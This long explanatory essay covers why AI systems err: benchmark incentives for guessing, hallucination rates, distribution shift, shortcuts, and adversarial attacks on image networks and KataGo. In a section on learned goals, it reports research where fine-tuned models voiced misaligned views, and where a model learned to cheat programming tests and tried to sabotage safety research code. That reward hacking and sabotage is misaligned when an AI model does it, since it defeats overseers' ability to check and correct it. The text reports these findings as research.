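Even if abstention solves the problem in principle, models still make up dates after this later training. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers strictly as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

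Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets three right. The guesser scores higher, 73 to 70, despite making 27 false statements.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, tell the model what it is, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *c* then has an expected score of

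c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A guess made with 90% confidence has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as abstaining, and anything less certain loses points on average. With *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and the guesser above scores 73 − 27 = 46 against the other model's 70.

Some school examinations already deduct marks for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence while dozens of other tests reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how cautious it is.

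The arithmetic is clearly right, but it shows only that developers have an incentive to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under both kinds of grading and compare the results, so it is still unclear how much of the problem comes from grading. Their remedy would also not help when a model is confidently wrong, as in the car wash example.

### When the prompt leaves the answer open

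Even a model that has learned every relevant fact can fail because the prompt doesn't contain enough information. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures this with a "reliability ceiling",

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where *X* is the prompt and *Y* the wanted output. *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the output, or how many bits of information it takes on average to specify it. *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the mutual information, or how many of those bits the prompt supplies.

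Suppose a café's customers order tea or coffee, hot or iced, and all four combinations are equally common. An order then contains two bits. If the prompt reveals only that the customer wants tea, it supplies one bit, so R* is 1/2. Any model has to guess whether the tea is hot or iced, and will get half the orders wrong. Majumdar's proof uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no processing of *X* can add information about *Y* that *X* doesn't contain, so the ceiling applies to models of every design and size. The ceiling is the same idea as the Bayes error, measured in bits, and the missing information is the irreducible term in Majumdar's scaling law.

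Majumdar splits the gap below 1 into two parts:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The resolvable gap, δᵣ, comes from information that exists but isn't in the prompt. If the café has a record of how this customer always takes tea, looking it up supplies the second bit and raises R* to 1. The subjective gap, δᵤ, comes from things that have no settled value. If the customer will decide on a whim when the drink arrives, no record can help. Majumdar proves that extra context from a search, a tool or a clarifying question can raise the ceiling by at most δᵣ.

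Tasks fall into three groups. Arithmetic and formal proofs have no gap, because the question determines the answer. Medical diagnosis may have a gap that more tests can close. Creative writing has a permanent gap, because readers' tastes differ. On benchmarks where the top models had nearly equal scores, Majumdar found that those scores were close to perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing tests. This fits the theory, although disagreement among graders could produce the same pattern.

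R* is a share of information, which can differ from the share of answers a model gets right. If a prompt reveals nine of an answer's ten independent bits, R* is 0.9, but a model will get the whole answer right only half the time. A low limit for poetry is also little cause for concern, since few people want a model to reproduce one particular poem.

The formula is least convincing for factual questions. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as part of the resolvable gap. But the question "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" is enough to determine the answer, and a model can store that fact in its weights. A model that gets it wrong is performing below the ceiling, and Kalai and colleagues' bound describes that kind of failure better.

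### Errors that no program can avoid

The strongest claims that errors are inevitable come from the theory of computation. The 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues is one example. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that uses diagonalisation, a method from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. The proof lists all the models in some collection, all the possible inputs, and each model's answers. It then defines the right answer to input 1 as the opposite of model 1's answer, the right answer to input 2 as the opposite of model 2's, and so on.

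| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Right answer | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. To make each model fail infinitely often, the construction has to return to each one again and again, for example in the order 1; 1, 2; 1, 2, 3; and so on. (The formula that Mohsin and colleagues print for this step reaches each model only once, but this order repairs the proof.)

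Putnam's argument that there can be no cleverest learning machine worked in much the same way. The version about language models is just as weak a guide to practice, because real birthdays and drug doses don't depend on any model's output.

Mohsin and colleagues' second argument avoids this objection because it concerns a question that nobody designed to make models fail. The halting problem asks whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers it correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, we could store the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest. That would give us the procedure Turing ruled out, so any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

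Mohsin and colleagues rightly add that users ask questions of this type, such as whether a loop in their code will terminate. But many loops are easy to analyse, and Turing's result concerns a single method that must give an answer for every program. No system can answer every question correctly, but one that says "I don't know" whenever it cannot find a proof can avoid false answers. This largely explains how Mohsin and colleagues can call hallucination inevitable while Kalai and colleagues deny it.

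Neither argument gives a rate of error. Majumdar criticises both Xu's and Mohsin's results for this, saying they show that failures must occur but not how many to expect. Suzuki and colleagues' reply, that infinitely many failures can still have a negligible total probability, also applies to both.

The birthday bound is harder to dismiss in this way because it does weight questions by how often they come up. It is still compatible with Suzuki and colleagues' theorem that enough good data can make hallucination arbitrarily rare. If the distribution of questions stays fixed, the share of facts that appear only once eventually shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. But for obscure facts this may take far more text than anyone has written, and new facts keep appearing after training ends. For both kinds of fact, abstaining or looking the answer up is more practical than waiting for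 the error rate to fall.

### How often current models hallucinate

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduces a benchmark of how well models recall facts without web search. It penalises wrong guesses by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which follows Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* = 0.5. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

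Scores have risen a great deal since then. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an early 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest on a later one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and net score in the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table gives their accuracy and net scores, and the other columns are calculated from those scores by subtraction and division.

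| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the last row probably understates progress. Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds. Right answers rose by 22 percentage points and unanswered questions by only three points, which suggests that most of the improvement came from recalling more facts. Models also abstained on a larger share of the questions they did not get right.

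Whether a 12% error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. With the *t* = 0.9 penalty, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than never answering. A model told about the larger penalty might abstain more often and score higher.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported that it was the least likely to hallucinate in benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis gives it a hallucination rate of 4%, compared with 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 (last column of the table). When Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't give the right answer, it nearly always abstains or answers only in part, so it is wrong on at most 4% of all questions. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, however. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions,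 much like the model that always answers "I don't know".

Web search supplies many of the missing facts. With search, GPT-5 reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong, so there was little left to improve. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures to explain why a harder test was needed. The new test has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and coding, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. Outside coding, models must cite sources for their claims, and an automated judge looks up the sources to check that they exist and support what the model wrote.

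Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a rate of 38.2%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Models often cited a real and relevant source for details it didn't contain, which search alone cannot prevent. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so the rates are approximate. They also date from February 2026, before any of the models in the table, and newer models would probably do better.

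## Failures when conditions differ from training

A test score measures how a system does on one mix of cases. The same models would probably have different hallucination rates on HalluHard if it had more questions about law and fewer about coding. Learning theory's guarantees likewise apply only to the distribution that the training data came from.

Suppose a spam filter gets 1% of its test messages wrong. A year later, 5% of incoming mail is of a kind that didn't exist when engineers trained the filter, such as scams with their text inside a picture. The filter gets only 60% of these right, but does as well as ever on the other 95% of mail. Its overall error is now

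0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

The error rate has almost tripled, and 5% of the mail accounts for two-thirds of the mistakes. Rerunning the original test would still give an error rate of 1%, because that test contains none of the new messages.

### A bound on error under a new distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much worse things can get. One of their examples is a filter that learns from current users' mail and then has to work for a new user. Call the old distribution *S* and the new one *T*. For any filter *h* that the learner could have produced,

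error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The first term is the filter's error on old mail. The second, ½*d*, measures how far apart the two distributions are for this learner. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of filters the learner could have produced, between how often the two filters disagree on old mail and how often they disagree on new mail. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on old and new mail that any single available filter can achieve.

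To prove the bound, let *h\** be the filter with the lowest combined error on old and new mail. On new mail, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½*d* higher on new mail than on old mail. On old mail, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of *h\**'s errors on old and new mail.

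In the example, 95% of the new mail has the same distribution as before, so no rate of disagreement can change by more than 5 percentage points. If one of the available filters classified everything correctly, λ would be zero and the bound would be 1% + 5% = 6%. The actual error is 2.95%, but it would have been 5.95% if the filter had misclassified every message in the other 5%, so the bound is close to the worst case.

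Engineers can estimate *d* without knowing which new messages are spam. They train a second classifier to tell old mail from new mail. If it does little better than chance, the two distributions are similar as far as classifiers of that type can detect. Estimating *d* from samples adds another term to the bound, and this term shrinks as the samples grow.

Nobody can estimate λ this way, because it depends on the right answers. Suppose a newsletter makes up 10% of everyone's mail, and all the old users report it as spam but the new user wants it. The messages are the same, so *d* is zero. Yet any filter that uses only the text must get the newsletter wrong for either the old users or the new one, so λ is at least 10%. Ben-David and colleagues therefore also study the case where the new user labels a few messages. They show how much weight to give these relevant labels against the plentiful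 labels from other people.

For large networks, the bound has the same weakness as the classical bounds on ordinary test error. A very flexible network can represent almost any rule, so unless the old and new mail overlap, some pair of possible networks will disagree on nearly all the new mail and almost none of the old. The second term is then close to 1 and the bound rules out no error rate, so only tests on the new cases can show how well the network does.

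### Many networks fit the same data

One reason networks fail in new conditions is that the training data often fit more than one rule. If every spam message in the data both contains "free" and comes from a stranger, a filter could learn to rely on the word, the sender or both. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two filters trained on the same data can behave differently on other mail.

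For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy varied many times as much on pixelated pictures. Networks that detect eye disease showed a similar pattern on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The paper calls this underspecification. Developers could not have used the standard test to choose among the copies, but they could have used a second test with pixelated pictures or the new camera, so they can find this fault if they know what conditions to test.

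Luck is only part of the explanation, because networks also tend to rely on some features more than others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them is using a shortcut, and will have trouble with a cow on a beach.

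Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a more serious case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system were labelled as pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, so knowing where an X-ray came from was very useful for predicting its label. Networks could identify the hospital system with over 99.9% accuracy.

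On new X-rays from the same two hospital systems, the pneumonia network gave a patient with pneumonia a higher score than one without it about 93% of the time. At a third hospital system, this fell to about 82%. Ranking patients by hospital system alone would have scored 86% on the original data, so a network could have scored well there with very little ability to detect pneumonia in the lungs.

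Using the hospital to predict pneumonia was a reasonable thing to learn from these images and labels alone. A doctor wouldn't do it, because doctors know from medical school that pneumonia is in the lungs. This makes it hard to say whether the fault lies with the network or its training data.

### Rebuilt test sets and broader training data

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set from new pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The networks they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the original.

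The networks kept nearly the same ranking on the new test, and an extra point on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition on the same test pictures had tuned the networks to those pictures, because tuning would have made the gains on the new test smaller than those on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the gap to noise in the human judgements used to match the difficulty of the two sets. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 of 11.7 points remained unexplained. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of fragile networks than it first seemed, though it shows how much a score can depend on details of selection that hardly anyone would notice.

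Training on more varied data has since narrowed such gaps. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. They compared it with a network trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy on the original test.

| Test pictures | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
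|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP's accuracy fell about half as much on the rebuilt test, and by 16 points instead of 51 on sketches. This doesn't necessarily show that CLIP copes better with unfamiliar images, because the internet has plenty of sketches and they may have been familiar to CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) by training CLIP models only on photographs, and much of the advantage on other styles disappeared.

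This hardly matters to someone who just wants a network that recognises sketches, because broad training data leave fewer cases that are new to the network and so make it more reliable. It matters more for the sceptic's question, because it suggests that the network's ability to handle cases that are still new has improved less than the table implies.

Some shortcuts seem to weaken as models and datasets grow. In tests using pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, people identified them by shape 96% of the time, while a standard 2015 network design did so about 22% of the time. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues reported 87% for a much larger network in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023).

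Results on benchmarks for distribution shift need some caution, however. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of interviews, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho called the usual way of studying the problem "completely broken". Researchers build a benchmark and then improve their methods until the score rises. By then they know what the shift is, which an engineer deploying a system doesn't know in advance. Cho wants researchers to specify the kind of shift first, and to settle on a method before testing it on any benchmark.

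### Learned goals and conduct

The same thing can happen when a system learns what to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles. The agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

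The researchers then put the coin elsewhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so its skill had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would have been less worrying, because its failure would have been obvious and it wouldn't have got any further.

Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of training levels made the agent go for it much more often. This remedy works only if someone has noticed that the coin is always at the right-hand end. Such a pattern is easy to notice in a game with one coin, but harder in a system that does many different things.

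In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The answers didn't mention the flaws, and nothing in the data was about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

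A control experiment helps explain this. When the requests said the insecure code was for a computer security class, the model learned from the same flawed answers but did not become misaligned elsewhere. A malicious assistant would secretly give someone dangerous code, but supplying it for a class is ordinary helpfulness. The original dataset fits both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", just as CoinRun fits both "get the coin" and "go right".

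It's less obvious why the model would learn the broader rule when the narrow one fits the data just as well. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated this after producing the effect with other data, including bad medical advice. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, they got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and saw the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. In later experiments, they trained models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, which required an extra penalty during training. Without the penalty, the general solution fitted the data with smaller changes to the weights. This looks like the bias towards simple solutions that helps networks generalise well in other settings.

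The effect can also arise without deliberately harmful data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, then trained it in real coding environments. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away.

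These experiments show that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training topic, and that the change is often easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. The practical difficulty is detecting the change, since the 20% rate appeared on questions that nobody would have thought to ask a coding model.

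### Inputs that someone chose to cause failure

The unfamiliar cases described so far arose by accident. People create adversarial inputs, such as the altered images that the neuroscientist complained about, by deliberately searching for cases that the network gets wrong. The alterations can be too small for a person to notice.

Part of the explanation is that many small changes can add up to a large one. A small colour picture consists of about 150,000 numbers, and a simple classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each weight has size 0.01 and each number changes by 0.01. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.04. If they all push the total in the same direction, it moves by 15. Ordinary camera noise is random, so the classifier can be very accurate on natural pictures and still be easy to fool. Real networks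 are more complicated, but small effects can add up in them too.

A low error rate is therefore less reassuring when someone is attacking the model, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works. Suzuki and colleagues' theorem that hallucinations can be made negligibly rare doesn't address this risk, because its probability is an average over ordinary use.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of neural networks, describes a cycle in which a defence stops a particular attack, someone finds another attack, and researchers propose a new defence. For instance, training on altered pictures protected networks against single-step attacks, and attackers then moved on to attacks with several steps. Such defences typically give little protection against kinds of attack they weren't designed for.

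### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak play

Neural networks are hard to defend against altered images because there are endless ways to alter an image. Programs that play the board game Go should be much easier to defend, because the rules allow only a limited set of moves, the programs play far better than people, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

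KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search plays out the promising ones and checks the results. KataGo trains by playing many games against itself and teaching the network to predict the stronger moves that the search finds.

In 2022, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of its games against that year's version, but lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the second program's groups. KataGo didn't recognise the danger to the ring until it was too late, and lost every stone in it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports wins even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to use the method without a computer's help and beat several other top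 programs.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, gave a plausible explanation in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones survives if it encloses enough secure empty points, which players call eyes. A rule of thumb based on the neighbouring corners usually shows whether an eye is secure, but it can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network seems to apply what works for ordinary groups, which is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense.

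In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developers had started a small share of its self-play games from hand-made positions containing rings. In the second, the researchers trained an attacker and KataGo in turn to beat each other, over nine rounds. In the third, they replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

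| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Hand-made positions, with a different kind of attack | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, with a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences had some effect. The version of KataGo trained on hand-made positions never lost to the original attacker, and the separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 steps. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it attacked. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring, all of which look about equally easy for a human player to handle.

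The second row of the table shows a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and then a rule against repeating positions stops it from taking one back. Wu described the network's output in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. The network's input includes which version of the repetition rule applies, but its predictions in these positions didn't change when Wu changed the rule. The choice of rule is irrelevant in more than 99.9% of positions, so ignoring it had almost no effect on the network's performance in training.

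The transformer result is evidence against one popular explanation, that convolutional networks focus too much on local detail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

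In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attacker, it cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The earlier defences also did well against known attackers, but were vulnerable to newly trained ones.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, thanks to more hand-made examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, in the number and type of their eyes, and in the fights around them, which creates more combinations than anyone can put in a training set. People can usually grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of most of the variations.

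In July 2026, with a two-stone head start, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory, with none of the strange play of the attacking programs. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours in total. The result surprised people in the Go world, but it is evidence of how much stronger KataGo is than the best human, and has no clear bearing on its blind spots.

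### Whether such failures are inherent

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that large networks are "intrinsically unreliable" because nobody can form a manageable theory of how one works. Engineers trust a pocket calculator because they understand its method, and tests confirm that understanding. Worden contrasts this with a device that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that it works for those 120 cases. He thinks the same is true of a neural network.

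This claim is too strong. If the 120 tests are a random sample of the multiplications that people will ask for, then passing them all shows with 95% confidence that the device is wrong less than 2.5% of the time. That calculation requires no theory of the device. Some general properties of networks can also be proved, although Worden says they can't. The compression-based guarantee for CIFAR-10 is one such property of a real network. Other methods can prove that no alteration below a certain size will change a network's answer for a given picture.

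Worden is right that the 2.5% figure gives no assurance about any particular multiplication, and that it stops applying if people start asking for different ones. He also accepts that a self-driving taxi could be safe enough if it drove better than people and nobody could sabotage it, so even on his view a network may be acceptable without being fully understood. He proposes putting the network inside a system with an explicit model of the world that can veto the network's actions.

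The evidence mostly suggests that better training reduces failures caused by accidental shifts. Varied data roughly halved the loss of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and changing a small number of training levels corrected much of the problem in CoinRun. If better training raised the spam filter's accuracy on the new messages from 60% to 90%, its overall error would fall from 2.95% to 1.45%. Some shift would remain, because spammers and the world in general keep producing new things. People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions.

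KataGo was superhuman and got stronger for years, but deliberate attacks could still exploit its blind spot for rings of stones. People can learn to handle rings from a few examples, so the weakness can't be a limit on all learning. It could still be a limit of self-play more than of neural networks. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider population of opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computation, since in their nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. Both proposals would keep neural networks. But Tseng and colleagues also think that a robust Go program will probably need significant design changes, so the sceptics have a better case on deliberate attacks than on ordinary distribution shift.

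How much this matters depends on who can choose the inputs. When a network sorts parts in a locked factory, its inputs mostly change by accident, and its owners can measure its errors and retrain it. With a public chatbot or spam filter, people try thousands of inputs and keep the ones that make it fail, so the effort needed to find a failure is more informative than the average error rate.

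## Whether networks go beyond the patterns in their data

KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring has a much simpler counterpart. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained small networks to copy a row of ten binary digits. They learned to do this when trained on all 1,024 possible rows. He then trained them only on rows ending in 0, which are the even numbers in binary, and tested them on odd numbers. Given a row of 1s, the network copied every digit correctly except the last, where it put a 0.

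### Why the network failed on odd numbers

*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) contains a four-digit version of the problem, in which two rules fit the training data perfectly and give different answers only on the test data.

| Input | Copy every digit | Copy three digits, then write 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 (training) | 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 (training) | 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 (training) | 1110 | 1110 |
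| 1111 (test) | 1111 | 1110 |

The people Marcus asked all followed the first rule. He accepted that the network's answer was also a reasonable induction, since the last digit of the output had been 0 in every example, but he objected that it differed from what people do.

The equations of backpropagation explain the result. For a weight that leads into an output unit, each update is

change = step size × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × *a*

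where *a* is the activity of the unit that the weight comes from. The target for the last digit is always 0 and the output lies between 0 and 1, so training keeps pushing that output towards 0. The other outputs don't appear in the formula, so learning to copy the first nine digits teaches the network nothing about copying the tenth. There is a similar problem at the input. The last input digit is always 0 in training, which makes *a* zero for every weight leading out of it, and those weights never move from their random starting values.

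More data of the same kind would not help, and some other kinds of data didn't help either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all ten digits, then used even numbers to teach it to reverse their order. The network still didn't reverse odd numbers correctly.

Other networks don't have this problem. A network with one input for the whole number and one weight *w* outputs *w* times the input. Training it on 2 → 2 and 4 → 4 makes *w* equal to 1, so it also copies 7 correctly. Sharing one weight across all ten digits would also work, because the first nine digits would train the weight that the tenth uses. Convolutional networks share weights across positions in much the same way. Marcus's result is therefore about the inductive bias of certain networks, and he said that other designs might avoid the problem.

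How well a network handles new words depends heavily on its design. Marcus trained a recurrent network, an older type that reads one word at a time, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose". It couldn't complete "a blicket is a" because each word had its own unit, and the unit for "blicket" had never been active in training. Current language models complete it easily. They split an unfamiliar word into tokens that appeared in their training data, and a transformer can learn to copy tokens from earlier in the text. This is consistent with Marcus's proof, which covers only inputs with some feature that never appeared in training. The proof therefore has little bearing on how current models will handle new words.

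### Systematic thought

Marcus was making an older argument more precise. In 1988 the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by proposing that thoughts have reusable parts, and that the mind applies rules to structures made of those parts, as a conventional computer does. A network needn't have any such structure, so someone could build one that handles the first sentence but not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn suspected that a network that handled both would do so either by an accident of training or by running a set of symbolic rules on unusual hardware.

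This argument is about what a design guarantees, and it leaves open whether training could give a network all the systematic abilities people have. The guarantee still matters for reliability, because without it a developer can't infer from a network's success on one sentence that it will handle a closely related one.

Language models have sometimes failed to go beyond the patterns in their training data. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time. Models could still reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the weakness was more in recalling facts from training than in understanding what "parent" means.

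### What counts as interpolation

Sceptics often say that networks interpolate between known examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests described below, calls a language model an "interpolative database" in *Deep Learning with Python*. He says networks manage "local generalization" to cases similar to their training data, while people are capable of "extreme generalization" to situations they have never experienced.

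When each example is a single number, interpolation means handling a new case that lies between the training examples, such as 5 when the examples are 2 and 8. When each example consists of many numbers, "between" usually means inside the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new cases almost never fall inside this hull.

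A rough calculation shows why. Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that these are independent and that there are 1,000 training pictures. The chance that a new picture has the highest or lowest value yet seen for a particular number is 2/1,001. The chance that it stays within the known range for all 3,072 numbers is

(1 − 2/1,001)^3,072 ≈ 0.2%

Any picture in the convex hull has to pass this test, so at least 99.8% of new pictures would be outside the hull. Real pixels aren't independent, but Balestriero and colleagues found that new pictures in standard datasets were nearly always outside the hull too. Collecting enough data to change this is impractical. For points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, it would take about 11 trillion examples before most new points fell inside the hull.

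By this definition, image networks extrapolate almost every time they classify a new picture, and they are usually right. This is a good reply to anyone who uses "extrapolation" loosely, but not to Marcus, who defines it differently. If the training examples are 101 and 011, then 111 is outside their convex hull, because the first two digits of any weighted average of the examples add up to 1, while those of 111 add up to 2. Marcus would still count 111 as inside the "training space", because each digit was 1 in at least one training example.

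Chollet instead means interpolation along a manifold, a curved surface on which the data lie within the larger space. This is a more plausible description of what networks learn, but nobody can specify the manifold for all written text, so people could decide after the fact that whatever a model got right must have been on it. A fair test has to state in advance what is new about the test cases.

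### Tests of new combinations

Lake and Baroni (2018) tested whether networks can use a familiar word in new combinations in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They wrote about 20,000 simple commands, such as "walk twice" and "turn left and run", and trained recurrent networks to translate them into sequences of actions. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best networks got over 99% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, alongside many combinations of the other verbs. Anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new jump commands right. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus cited an early version of these results as support for doubts that he had raised, as had Fodor and Pylyshyn.

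Five years later, the same two researchers got much better results with a transformer. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained it on a long series of small invented languages. Each had a few examples and some new combinations to translate, and word meanings kept changing, so memorising them didn't help. On a test with nonsense words, people gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time, and the network did about as well. It also made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands.

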